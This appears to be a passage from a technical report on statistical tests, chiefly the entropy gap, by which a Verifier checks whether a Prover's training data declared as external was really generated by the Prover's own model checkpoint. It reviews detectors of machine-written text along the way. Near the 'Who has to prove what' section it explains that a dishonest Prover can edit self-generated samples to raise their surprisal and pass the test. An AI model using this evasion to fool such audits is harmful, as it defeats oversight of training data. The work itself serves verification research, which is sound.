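The likelihood test compares surprisal with entropy one position at a time. Let $y_1, \dots, y_N$ be the tokens of the text, and let $p_n$ be the preceding checkpoint's probabilities for the $n$th token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The surprisal and the entropy at position $n$ are

$$z_n = -\ln p_n(y_n), \qquad H_n = -\sum_{y} p_n(y) \ln p_n(y)$$

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The entropy gap is the average difference between the two:

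$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (z_n - H_n)$$

At a position where the checkpoint gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.04 nats. If the text continues with the first token, the surprisal is 0.69, which is 0.35 below the entropy. If it continues with either of the others, the surprisal is 1.39, which is 0.35 above. The entropy depends on the preceding tokens, so the Verifier recalculates it at every position.

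Surprisal and entropy are both small for predictable text. A human-written sorting routine with an average surprisal of 0.2 nats would count as typical output only if the checkpoint's average entropy along it were also about 0.2 nats.

### Why the gap shrinks with length

Suppose the checkpoint did generate the text by drawing each token from $p_n$. This is sampling at temperature 1, in which the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Write $D_n = z_n - H_n$ for the difference at one position. Given everything before position $n$, its expected value is

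$$\mathbb{E}[D_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}] = \sum_y p_n(y)\,(-\ln p_n(y)) - H_n = 0$$

because the sum is the definition of $H_n$. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale difference sequence, and its running total a martingale. The standard picture is a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler may bet more after a win or a loss, so the bets depend on the past, but the expected winnings from the next bet are always zero.

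This property makes it possible to analyse the gap even though the tokens of a text depend heavily on one another. For two positions $m < n$, the tokens before $n$ already fix $D_m$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[D_m D_n] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_m \,\mathbb{E}[D_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}]\big] = 0$$

The differences are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Given the past, the variance at position $n$ is

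$$v_n = \sum_y p_n(y)\,(\ln p_n(y))^2 - H_n^2$$

which the Verifier can compute from the same probabilities as the entropy. If these variances average $\sigma^2$, the sum of $N$ differences has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{N}$, and the gap, which divides the sum by $N$, has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Four times as much text halves the random variation.

Dividing the sum by its standard deviation gives the standardised score:

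$$S = \frac{\sum_n (z_n - H_n)}{\sqrt{\sum_n v_n}}$$

For long texts from the checkpoint, $S$ approximately follows the standard normal distribution. This follows from the martingale central limit theorem, which *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) applies to sums of token log probabilities to set the threshold of a detector of machine-written text. The approximation requires that no small group of tokens supplies most of the variance. It may be poor for computer code, where the next token is often nearly certain and the variance comes from the few positions where the program could have continued in several ways, so 200 tokens of code may fit the normal distribution only about as well as 30 tokens of ordinary text.

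The derivation also assumes that the tokens were sampled from $p_n$. If the Prover generated the text at another temperature, with a different prompt, or from much older weights, this assumption fails and the expected difference between surprisal and entropy is generally not zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a checkpoint's entropy averages 1.2 nats over a hypothetical 200-token solution, and the per-token gap between surprisal and entropy has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats. The standard error of the mean gap is then $1.5/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.106 nats.

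If the average surprisal is 1.25 nats, the gap is 0.05 and the score is about 0.5. About 64% of the checkpoint's own samples would score further from zero, so the text is typical of its output. If the average surprisal is 2.0 nats, the gap is 0.8 and the score is about 7.5. Under the normal approximation, the probability of such a score is below one in a trillion. That figure is too low, because rare tokens with very high surprisal make extreme scores more common than the normal distribution implies, but the text is still very unlikely to be an unaltered sample from this checkpoint.

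A score of 0.5 is weaker evidence than it looks. An external text with an expected gap of 0.05 would often score 0.5 too, and the Verifier would need about 8,100 tokens for a gap that size to reach three standard errors. No solution in the file is that long. The score shows only that the text is compatible with the checkpoint, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many external texts would also be compatible.

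### Theorems on the error rates

Mudireddy and colleagues proved that as a text sampled from the model grows longer, the probability that its gap exceeds any fixed size tends to zero. They follow the argument above to show that the covariances vanish and the variances add, and then apply Chebyshev's inequality, by which a random quantity is more than $k$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $1/k^2$. They assume only that the surprisals are bounded, which holds if every token the model can generate has a probability above some floor, such as $10^{-10}$. The text need not be stationary, and distant tokens may depend on each other as strongly as neighbouring ones.

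Their experiments agree with the theorem. They generated texts with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, drawing each token from the 100 most probable, and the average surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy in every example they plotted. A magazine article and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro both scored several standard deviations above the entropy under Llama 3.1, while the passage from *Alice in Wonderland* and one from *The Great Gatsby* scored several below. These selected examples do not measure error rates. The theorem does not imply the results for external text, and Mudireddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether text from another source must have a nonzero gap.

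The fraction of grammatical texts with a gap near zero shrinks exponentially with length. This offers a Verifier little reassurance, because a tutor does not choose grammatical texts at random. A tutor's solution answers the same exercise as the model's, in the same programming language and often in the same style.

Chebyshev's inequality is also a weak guarantee. At three standard deviations it allows an error of up to 11%, where the normal distribution gives 0.3%. Radvand and colleagues replaced it with a bound that falls exponentially with length. For text that the checkpoint generated itself,

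$$\Pr(|G| \ge t) \le 2\exp\left[-\frac{Nt}{2c\ln K}\,\min\left(1, \frac{t}{c \ln K}\right)\right], \qquad c = \frac{4\sqrt{2}}{\ln 2} \approx 8.16$$

where $K$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $t$ is the tolerance that the Verifier chooses. At realistic tolerances the exponent is proportional to $Nt^2$, so halving the tolerance requires four times as much text for the same guarantee. The difficulty in the proof is that surprisal has no natural upper limit. A token with a probability of one in a billion has a surprisal of 20.7 nats, but the checkpoint almost never generates one, and for this reason the vocabulary size enters only through its logarithm.

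This protection no longer applies when another source wrote the text, because a person can use a word to which the checkpoint gives almost no probability. If the source chooses the $n$th token with probabilities $q_n$, the expected surprisal at that position is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_y q_n(y)\ln p_n(y)$. Radvand and colleagues prove that the average surprisal converges to the average cross-entropy, again exponentially fast, if neither $p_n$ nor $q_n$ gives any token a positive probability smaller than some $\epsilon$. The bound then involves $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ instead of $\ln K$.

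Their test attributes a text to the checkpoint if $|G| \le t$. Two errors are possible, and they need different assumptions.

- A miss occurs when the checkpoint generated the text but the gap exceeds $t$. The bound above covers this directly, whatever the other possible sources are.
- A false alarm occurs when the text is external but the gap is within $t$. To bound its probability, Radvand and colleagues assume a minimum distance: along any text from an external source, the average cross-entropy differs from the checkpoint's average entropy by more than some positive number $\delta$. If $t$ is less than half of $\delta$, the probability of a false alarm falls exponentially with $N$.

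The guarantees are far too loose to use as they stand. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.5 nats, the Verifier would need hundreds of thousands of tokens to guarantee a miss rate below 1%. In an appendix, Radvand and colleagues therefore limit the surprisal of any single token to $L = \ln(1/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a small probability such as 0.001. Limiting it lowers the expected surprisal of the checkpoint's own text slightly, so they add a correction, computed at each position before looking at the token, that restores the expected value to the entropy. The bounds become

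$$\Pr(\text{miss}) \le 2e^{-2Nt^2/L^2}, \qquad \Pr(\text{false alarm}) \le 2e^{-2N(\delta - t)^2/L^2}$$

where $\delta$ is now the minimum distance after limiting. For $\tau = 0.001$, a distance of one nat and a tolerance of half a nat, 506 tokens guarantee that both errors stay below 1%, and 726 tokens guarantee 0.1%.

Even these bounds are loose. In the 200-token example, suppose external solutions have an expected gap of 0.8 nats and the Verifier sets the tolerance at 0.4. The bound on each error is 52%, which is nearly useless, while the normal approximation puts the miss rate at about 0.02%, since 0.4 is 3.8 standard errors. The bound has to hold for any checkpoint, so it is calculated from the largest variance possible for values between 0 and 6.9 nats, which is about 12. The variance in the example is 2.25. For routine work, a Verifier would do better to use the standardised score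 and check its accuracy on fresh samples from the checkpoint. The bounds are more useful for showing how the errors depend on length and tolerance.

How much better could another test do? Radvand and colleagues also give a limit that applies to every test, for the simplified case in which both sources draw each token independently from fixed distributions, $P_A$ for the checkpoint and $P_B$ for the other source:

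$$\Pr(\text{false alarm}) + \Pr(\text{miss}) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-N \cdot \text{KL}(P_B \| P_A)}$$

The KL divergence measures the average evidence per token. If it is only 0.01 nats, as it might be for a closely related model, no test on 200 tokens can bring the sum of the two error rates below 6.8%. Reaching 1% would take at least 391 tokens. In the same simplified setting, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, note that if the Verifier fixes the rate of one type of error, the other falls roughly as $e^{-N \cdot \text{KL}}$ under the best test.

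### A blind spot

The entropy gap can be zero even when the KL divergence is large, and the test then fails however long the text is.

Suppose that at every position the checkpoint gives three tokens probabilities $p = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$, as above, and another source uses $q = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$. The entropy of $p$ is 1.04 nats. The expected surprisal of the other source's text under the checkpoint is $0.5 \times 0.69 + 0.5 \times 1.39$, which is also 1.04 nats. The expected gap between surprisal and entropy is therefore zero, although the KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ is 0.35 nats per token, enough for the best test to separate the two sources within a few dozen tokens.

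The reason is an identity that Varshney and colleagues use for whole languages and that *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) applies position by position along a text. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the true source plus the KL divergence. Subtracting the checkpoint's entropy gives the expected gap at one position:

$$\mathbb{E}[z_n - H_n] = \text{KL}(q_n \| p_n) + H(q_n) - H(p_n)$$

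In the example, the KL divergence adds 0.35, but the other source's entropy is 0.69, which is 0.35 lower than the checkpoint's, so the two cancel. Subtracting the other source's entropy from the average surprisal, instead of the checkpoint's, would leave exactly the KL divergence. The Verifier cannot do this because it does not know the probabilities with which a tutor chose each word. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes the same obstacle in evaluating text generators, where the generator's entropy is unknown and the usual thousand or so samples are far too few to estimate it.

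The danger therefore comes from sources that are more predictable than the checkpoint. The tutoring company's solutions are "rather uniform", and a company that makes its staff follow a template might produce low-entropy text, as might another model running at a low temperature. A source that is more random than the checkpoint always has a positive gap, because both parts of the formula are positive. A much more predictable source can have a negative gap, as the passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* did. A Verifier that looks only for high surprisal would miss negative gaps, so the test should reject large gaps in both directions. But some sources in between always have a gap of zero.

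The minimum-distance assumption excludes sources like these. Radvand and colleagues offer a simpler sufficient condition, which is that the average KL divergence exceeds the checkpoint's entropy by a positive margin. Its sufficiency follows from the identity because the other source's entropy cannot be negative. The condition is demanding, since in the running example the KL divergence would have to exceed 1.2 nats per token, and a tutor's solutions might differ from the model's by much less. The Verifier cannot check either this condition or the weaker minimum-distance assumption without knowing the source.

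### Known rivals and token ranks

If the Verifier can name the rival source and has its probabilities, it can use the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the whole text under the checkpoint divided by its probability under the rival, and its logarithm is

$$\Lambda = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln \frac{p_n(y_n)}{q_n(y_n)}$$

which is the text's total surprisal under the rival minus its total surprisal under the checkpoint. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no other test with the same false alarm rate has a lower miss rate when both distributions are fully known. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), a detector that works on a model's internal activations, relies on the same lemma, but its guarantee holds only if the activations follow the distributions the method assumes.

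In the blind-spot example, a 200-token text from the other source contains about 100 occurrences of the first token, which contribute nothing, and about 100 of the second, which contribute $\ln(0.25/0.5) = -0.69$ each. The total is about −69, so the text is about $10^{30}$ times more likely under the other source than under the checkpoint. A 200-token text from the checkpoint would almost certainly contain the third token, which the other source cannot produce.

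A Verifier would use this comparison when it suspects a particular alternative, such as another model that the Prover owns. Radvand and colleagues extend it to two lists of candidate models and attribute the text to the list containing the model with the lowest average surprisal. Their error bounds do not depend on the checkpoint's entropy, but they require a minimum KL divergence between the candidates. The blind-spot pair meets this requirement. With the limit on surprisal described above and a minimum divergence of one nat, a comparison between two models needs 440 tokens to guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, and each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only about 220 tokens. The comparison always selects a candidate, even if a person wrote the text.

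When the rival source is unknown, the Verifier can test whether tokens occur in the proportions the checkpoint's probabilities predict. At each position, the Verifier puts the vocabulary in a fixed order and divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then picks a uniformly random point within the segment of the token that occurred. If the checkpoint generated the text, that segment was chosen with probability equal to its length, so the point is uniform between 0 and 1. This holds at every position whatever came before, so the points from a whole text are independent and exactly uniform, and the test needs no large-sample approximation.

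In the blind-spot example, the first token occupies the segment from 0 to 0.5, the second 0.5 to 0.75, and the third 0.75 to 1. Text from the other source never lands above 0.75 and lands between 0.5 and 0.75 twice as often as it should. A standard way to measure the mismatch is the Cramér–von Mises statistic. The Verifier sorts the $N$ points from smallest to largest, $u_1 \le \dots \le u_N$, and compares each one with its expected place:

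$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(u_k - \frac{k - 1/2}{N}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12N}$$

For 200 tokens from the other source $T$ averages about 2.2, while for uniform points it exceeds 0.46 only 5% of the time.

The fixed order matters because the second and third tokens have the same probability and hence the same surprisal. A text from either source has surprisals of 0.69 and 1.39 in equal proportions, so no test that uses only the surprisals can distinguish the two sources. If the Verifier ordered tokens by probability and broke ties at random, it would lose the information that the third token never appears.

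Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a version of this test that lets customers check whether a company selling access to an open model is really running that model or a cheaper substitute. For each prompt, the customer requests one response from the company and generates many from a trusted copy of the model. A formula gives each response a score, and the customer records where the company's response ranks among the trusted ones. If the models are the same, these ranks are uniformly distributed, which Zhu and colleagues check with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. They prove that the test detects any difference between the models if different responses always have different scores. No practical score has this property, so they compared five candidates, including likelihood and entropy, in 500 trials. The average logarithm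 of each token's rank in the model's list of likely next tokens best distinguished a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from a compressed copy.

Ranking whole responses takes a Verifier more compute than ranking tokens, because it has to generate many new responses to every prompt it tests. However, it can generate them with whatever sampling settings the Prover declares. Ranking tokens takes only the probabilities that the entropy test already uses, but Zhu and colleagues did not evaluate that version. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the customer's problem as a comparison of two sets of samples. According to *DiFR* (2025), the method needs no probabilities, only a way to measure how similar two texts are. A Verifier could apply it to a whole file by comparing the recorded solutions with new ones from the preceding checkpoint.

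Rank tests can also miss differences between the source and the checkpoint. If the checkpoint always gives two tokens equal probability and the source strictly alternates between them, the entropy gap is exactly zero and the points are spread evenly over the interval. Only a test that uses the order of the points will easily detect the pattern. Any test without a specified alternative is sensitive to some departures from the checkpoint's probabilities and not to others, so it makes sense to run several and tighten each threshold to keep the overall error rate fixed.

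### Who has to prove what

All these tests measure how well a text fits the checkpoint, but the Verifier must first choose what to assume about the text (the null hypothesis). That choice determines which of the two errors the Verifier can control.

Radvand and colleagues assume that text is external until the test shows otherwise, on the principle that a person accused of using a banned model is "innocent until proven guilty". A Verifier following them would flag solutions whose gap is close to zero and treat the rest as external. It would mainly want to limit false alarms, which would accuse an honest Prover of filing its model's output as purchased text. The Verifier cannot tell from the checkpoint's probabilities how often external text has a gap near zero, which is why Radvand and colleagues need the minimum-distance assumption. For a source in the blind spot, the false alarm rate approaches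 100%.

Detectors of machine-written text have the same weakness. According to *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026), neither *AdaDetectGPT* nor its predecessor Fast-DetectGPT controls the probability of flagging human text. The usual remedy is to set the threshold using text known to be human. For the tutoring file, the Verifier would need solutions to similar exercises that certainly did not come from the model, such as ones published before the Prover built it. The resulting false alarm rate would apply only to text that resembles those solutions.

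The alternative is to assume that every text declared as external is self-generated, then look for evidence that it isn't. The Verifier clears a solution if it is implausible as the checkpoint's own output, for instance if its standardised score is above 2.33, which would be true of about 1% of the checkpoint's samples under the normal approximation. The Verifier can now limit the miss rate without assuming anything about tutors, because that rate depends only on the checkpoint, which the Verifier can sample as often as it likes. It can also use any combination of statistics. A blind spot in them means that the Verifier fails to clear some honest text, but it no longer undermines the limit on the miss rate.

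The test may leave many external solutions under suspicion. If they have the length and spread of the running example, it clears almost all of them when the expected gap is 0.8 nats, but only about 8% when the gap is 0.1 nats. Length matters as much. If the solutions have 20 tokens instead of 200, the test clears only about half of them even at 0.8 nats. Short answers and standard routines would stay under suspicion even if the Prover had obtained them honestly.

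The two approaches can use the same statistic and threshold, but the first treats texts that score near zero as evidence of a false declaration, while the second treats them as undecided. The second better suits a rule that requires the Prover to show that its data is external, because the Prover can often settle undecided cases with invoices, drafts or the tutors' names. To accuse the Prover of lying, the Verifier should meet the first approach's stricter standard and estimate from comparable external text how often an honestly declared file would look like this one.

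Because the test clears only samples that are implausible under the model, a dishonest Prover can simply edit self-generated samples to raise their surprisal. The 1% guarantee covers only unaltered samples. In the running example, a self-generated solution needs about 49 nats of extra surprisal in total to be cleared, and a Prover with access to its own checkpoint can see exactly which tokens to replace.

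## What detectors of machine-written text contribute

Most experiments with statistics like the entropy gap come from work on a related problem, telling machine-written text from human writing. Teachers, publishers and website operators want to know whether a person wrote an essay or a review, and they usually don't know which model might have written it or what prompt it received. Researchers mostly report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen machine-written text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

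### Token ranks and small rewrites

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), an early tool for detecting generated text, coloured each word by how highly a small GPT-2 model ranked it among all possible next words. Words in the top 10 appeared in green, the rest of the top 100 in yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 in red and all others in purple. Generated text came out mostly green and yellow. Gehrmann and colleagues reasoned that most systems sample from the most probable tokens because this makes the text more fluent.

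The test used 50 articles from each of three human and three machine sources. Two of the machine sources were GPT-2 samples, one generated at a low temperature and the other restricted to the 40 most probable tokens. A simple classifier that used only the share of words in each colour reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one that used average probability. Human authors used words outside the model's top 100 predictions about 2.4 times as often as the machines did. The colours raised 35 students' accuracy at spotting generated text from 54% to 72%.

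The tool also displayed the entropy at each position, so it showed both quantities needed to compute the entropy gap, but it did not subtract one from the other. Its fixed colour boundaries would not suit a Verifier, because a checkpoint that samples from its full distribution sometimes chooses words outside its top 100, as often as its probabilities imply. The Verifier therefore has to compare the ranks with those probabilities, as the rank test described earlier does.

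Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each text with slightly altered versions of itself. A separate model, T5, blanks out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, then fills the gaps. After 100 such rewrites, the score of a text $x$ is

$$d(x) = \ln p(x) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \ln p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

where $p$ is the suspected model and $\tilde{x}_i$ are the rewrites. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities improves the results slightly. If the model generated the text, most rewrites should be less probable than the original, because they replace words the model chose with words it did not. A rewrite of human text may be more or less probable. Mitchell and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of curvature, on the assumption that small rewrites behave like small steps in a continuous space of meanings. A high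 score then means that the text lies near a local peak of the model's probability.

DetectGPT's AUROC, averaged over five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, was 0.97 on news articles, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier method. On Wikipedia passages the averages were 0.92 and 0.87, and DetectGPT's AUROC fell to 0.79 for the largest model.

Like the entropy gap, this score subtracts a baseline from the text's log probability, so an unusual topic alone does not lower it. But the baseline depends on how T5 rewrites text, and no theory gives the score that the model's own samples should have, so a Verifier could only find it by experiment.

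### Fast-DetectGPT as the standardised entropy gap

DetectGPT runs the model 100 times to score 100 rewrites. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead draws alternative tokens at each position from the model's probabilities given the original preceding tokens, and compares the log probability of the actual token with those of the alternatives. One pass through the model gives all the probabilities needed. On the same news texts from five models, Fast-DetectGPT took about 4 minutes and DetectGPT took 22 hours.

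The score is the text's log probability, minus the mean for the alternatives, divided by their standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\ln p(y) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

Suppose the suspected model both proposes the alternatives and scores them. Then $\ln p(y)$ is minus the total surprisal, $-\sum_n z_n$. The average log probability of the alternatives at position $n$ is $-H_n$, so $\tilde{\mu} = -\sum_n H_n$. The alternatives at different positions are independent, so their variances add up to $\sum_n v_n$, with $v_n$ as defined in the last section. Therefore

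$$d = \frac{-\sum_n z_n + \sum_n H_n}{\sqrt{\sum_n v_n}} = -S$$

Fast-DetectGPT's score is the standardised entropy gap with the sign reversed. Its numerator combines two old detection methods, likelihood and entropy, and Bao and colleagues were surprised at how well the combination worked. Across five models and three kinds of text, the average AUROC was 0.50 for entropy alone, 0.87 for likelihood alone, 0.96 for DetectGPT and 0.99 for Fast-DetectGPT.

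The statistic is the same as in the likelihood test, but the reported values do not match the theory behind that test. Bao and colleagues found that machine-written texts typically scored around 3 and human texts around 0. But the martingale argument implies that samples drawn from a model's unchanged probabilities should average 0 under that model.

The human result has a simple explanation. Imagine making all of a model's predictions slightly more or less confident, by raising every probability to the power $\beta$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. The rate at which this changes the surprisal of token $y_n$ is

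$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\left[-\ln\frac{p_n(y_n)^{\beta}}{\sum_y p_n(y)^{\beta}}\right]_{\beta=1} = z_n - H_n$$

which is that token's contribution to the entropy gap. Training minimises the average surprisal of the training text. When it has gone as far as it can, no uniform change in confidence reduces that average any further, so the average of $z_n - H_n$ over text of that kind must be zero. A well-trained base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, therefore has an average entropy gap of about zero on the human writing it learned from. Particular authors and subjects can still lie well above or below the average.

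This widens the blind spot described earlier. If an honest Prover has already trained on thousands of a tutoring company's solutions, its checkpoint may fit them so well that the gap for the next batch is near zero too. The Verifier should therefore test solutions from the start of the file, before the model has adapted to the tutors' style.

The machine result is harder to explain. Mitchell and colleagues, whose experimental design Bao and colleagues largely followed, describe their samples as drawn from the model's raw probabilities. Such samples should score about 0. Generation software may be the cause, since it often discards improbable tokens unless the user turns this off, which makes the text more predictable than the model's entropy implies. Whatever the cause, a high AUROC shows only that machine and human texts have different gaps, not that the machine texts have a gap of zero,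 which the likelihood test assumes.

### A ratio of two perplexities

A text can be much harder to predict without its prompt, and most users of a detector don't know the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem, after the prompt "Can you write a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist?" Without the prompt, the words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" in one sentence are very surprising, so a simple likelihood test would attribute the answer to a person.

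Their method, Binoculars, estimates how surprising a text on this subject ought to be by using two related models, Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions. Let $r_n$ be the base model's probabilities and $p_n$ the instruction-tuned model's. The score is

$$B = \frac{-\sum_n \ln p_n(y_n)}{-\sum_n \sum_y r_n(y) \ln p_n(y)}$$

Binoculars divides the text's total surprisal under the tuned model by the surprisal expected if the base model had chosen each token. Total surprisal divided by the number of tokens is the logarithm of perplexity, so Binoculars is a ratio of two log perplexities. Fast-DetectGPT can also use one model to propose tokens and another to score them, and that version subtracts the expected surprisal instead of dividing by it.

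If the two models are identical, the denominator is the total entropy and $B = 1 + G/\bar{H}$, where $G$ is the entropy gap and $\bar{H}$ the average entropy. In the running example, where the entropy is 1.2 nats, a gap of 0.05 gives a score of 1.04 and a gap of 0.8 gives 1.67. Hans and colleagues found this version competitive, though two different models worked better. A Verifier should prefer the difference to the ratio, because the average entropy of computer code may be close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small errors.

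Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false alarm rate of 0.01%. Human texts scored about 1 on average, which is also the expected score of unrestricted samples from the base model. Binoculars recognised about 90% of the GPT-4 answers in a published collection, but only 54 of 129 answers that Hans and colleagues generated through OpenAI's interface in March 2024.

Binoculars also classified 3 of 11 famous texts as machine-written, including the US Constitution, which had an average surprisal of 0.67 nats per token compared with an expected value of 0.88. Hans and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, since a model that has memorised a document is likely to generate it. But a Verifier would need to classify the Constitution as external data, however easily the model can recite it. The likelihood test might do so, because it also rejects text that is too predictable.

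### Trained classifiers and newer detectors

Another approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples of human and machine text. The classifier may use summary statistics, such as the share of words in each rank group. According to *STADEE* (2023), Ippolito and colleagues got better results with 50 rank groups than with four. The developer can instead fine-tune a neural network on the text itself. OpenAI did this with RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, to recognise GPT-2's output.

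Such classifiers often fail on models and subjects missing from their training data. In tests by Bao and colleagues, the smaller RoBERTa detector had an AUROC of 0.75 on ChatGPT's texts and 0.57 on GPT-4's. Fast-DetectGPT, using two small open models, had 0.96 and 0.91. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of essays by non-native English speakers.

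A Verifier could train a classifier more easily, because it can generate as many examples of the checkpoint's output as it likes. The other class, "every other source", is harder because the Verifier can only collect examples of it. A classifier trained on published programming solutions might learn to recognise the style of textbooks and then misjudge the tutors' solutions. A classifier would be safer as an extra statistic in the approach that presumes a text to be self-generated, because the Verifier can measure on fresh samples how often the classifier wrongly clears the checkpoint's own text.

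Detectors in 2025 and 2026 have developed in two directions. *AdaDetectGPT* and the work of Radvand and colleagues attach error rates to statistics that earlier researchers had used without guarantees, and these results apply directly to the likelihood test. Other researchers look for signals common to all models. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the text is a single sentence, and uses a small model to measure the text's perplexity before and after. It combines the two perplexities in five ways, such as their difference and their ratio, and checks whether each result better fits the values typical of human or of machine text in that subject area. It follows the majority of the five results, and can give no verdict if neither fits. La Cava and Tagarelli argue that machine text tends to have more uniform perplexities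 before shuffling and more scattered ones after it.

The reported false alarm rates of one detection method are up to 17 times lower than those of earlier methods. But the method ignores, by design, which model generated the text, and the Verifier needs this information.

### The Verifier's advantages and its harder question

A Verifier has the weights of the suspected source, which greatly improves detection. Bao and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT on news articles generated by Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.93 when it used Llama 2 for scoring and 0.70 when it used two smaller models instead. Much research on detection tries to make up for not having the source's weights. *Glimpse* (2024), for example, estimates the probabilities that a closed model's owner does not reveal, so that Fast-DetectGPT can use that model for scoring. A Verifier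 can compute all of these probabilities from the checkpoint.

It usually has the prompt too, since a training record normally contains both the prompt and the response. The capybara problem then disappears, unless the Prover altered or removed the prompt before training, as STaR does when it uses hints.

The Verifier can also pool many samples. In the running example, detecting a gap of 0.05 nats takes about 8,100 tokens, or 41 solutions of 200 tokens each. Pooling works best when all the solutions come from the same source, because mixing sources dilutes the gap.

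However, the Verifier has a harder task than a general detector, because it must also distinguish the checkpoint's output from that of other models. If the tutors wrote their solutions with ChatGPT, a general detector would correctly flag them as machine-written, but a Verifier that relied on it would falsely accuse a Prover who had truthfully declared them external. High scores on human-versus-machine benchmarks therefore do not show how often the likelihood test raises false alarms when the text came from another model.

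### Experiments with the exact model

Radvand and colleagues tested both situations with access to the generating model's probabilities. They randomly chose 500 texts from each of several collections and had a model generate a 300-token version of each text from its first 30 tokens.

**Attribution among known models.** The first experiment used news articles, Wikipedia passages and four models: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion), Falcon (7 billion) and Qwen (32 billion). It attributed each text to the model that gave it the lowest average surprisal, without using the entropy gap.

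| Model | Misses, news | Misses, Wikipedia | False alarms, news | False alarms, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3 | 14% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Falcon | 0% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Here a miss is a text by the named model that the test attributed to another model, and a false alarm is a text by another model that the test attributed to the named one. Radvand and colleagues attribute Llama 3's high miss rates to its family resemblance to Llama 2. The numbers only partly support this explanation. Every missed Llama 3 text counts as a false alarm for another model, and on news, false alarms were equally common for Llama 2 and Falcon. If the four models contributed equal numbers of texts, the test attributed only about half of the missed Llama 3 articles to Llama 2.

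The second experiment used the entropy gap to separate a model's texts from human ones, and added a collection of short stories from Reddit. The models were Llama 3, Qwen and Erebus, a 20-billion-parameter model trained on novels and stories. Radvand and colleagues expected Erebus's texts to be hard to distinguish from human writing. The table gives the share of each model's texts that each of three methods caught while flagging at most 1% of the human texts.

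| Text | Model | Entropy gap | Binoculars | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Llama 3 | 97% | 99% | 89% |
| | Erebus | 100% | 89% | 2% |
| | Qwen | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Wikipedia | Llama 3 | 96% | 96% | 1% |
| | Erebus | 92% | 86% | 5% |
| | Qwen | 72% | 26% | 1% |
| Stories | Llama 3 | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| | Erebus | 99% | 99% | 46% |
| | Qwen | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The entropy gap was the most consistent of the three methods, although likelihood did better on Llama 3's stories. The entropy gap did worst for Qwen on Wikipedia passages, where the facts leave little choice of words and human and machine continuations are about equally probable. Solutions to a programming exercise are probably more like these passages than like short stories.

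With 500 human texts, a false alarm rate of 1% means five texts, so the threshold depends on a few unusual passages. Five false alarms in 500 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Radvand and colleagues flagged a text whenever its gap fell below a threshold, which they set using the human texts, rather than testing whether the gap was close to zero. They did this because the score included the 30 human-written opening tokens, which shift the gap. The experiment would have worked equally well if the model's own texts had had strongly negative gaps, as Bao and colleagues' results suggest theirs did. It is therefore good evidence that human and model-generated texts have different gaps, but weaker evidence for the Verifier's assumption that self-generated text has a gap near zero.

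**Text length.** A repeat of the detection experiment used only the first 10 to 150 tokens after the prompt. In most cases 30 to 150 tokens were enough to come within two percentage points of the result at 150 tokens. News and stories usually needed 20 to 30 tokens, and Wikipedia passages 50 to 100. Accuracy can level off like this while detection is still far from perfect. The comparison stopped at 150 tokens, so we can't tell from it whether several hundred more would have improved the difficult cases.

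### What carries over to a training record

The algebra and length requirements apply to any text, so a Verifier can reuse the statistic and the finding that a few hundred tokens of ordinary prose often suffice. The error rates come mostly from news, encyclopaedia passages and fiction, and may not hold for the text in a reinforcement learning record.

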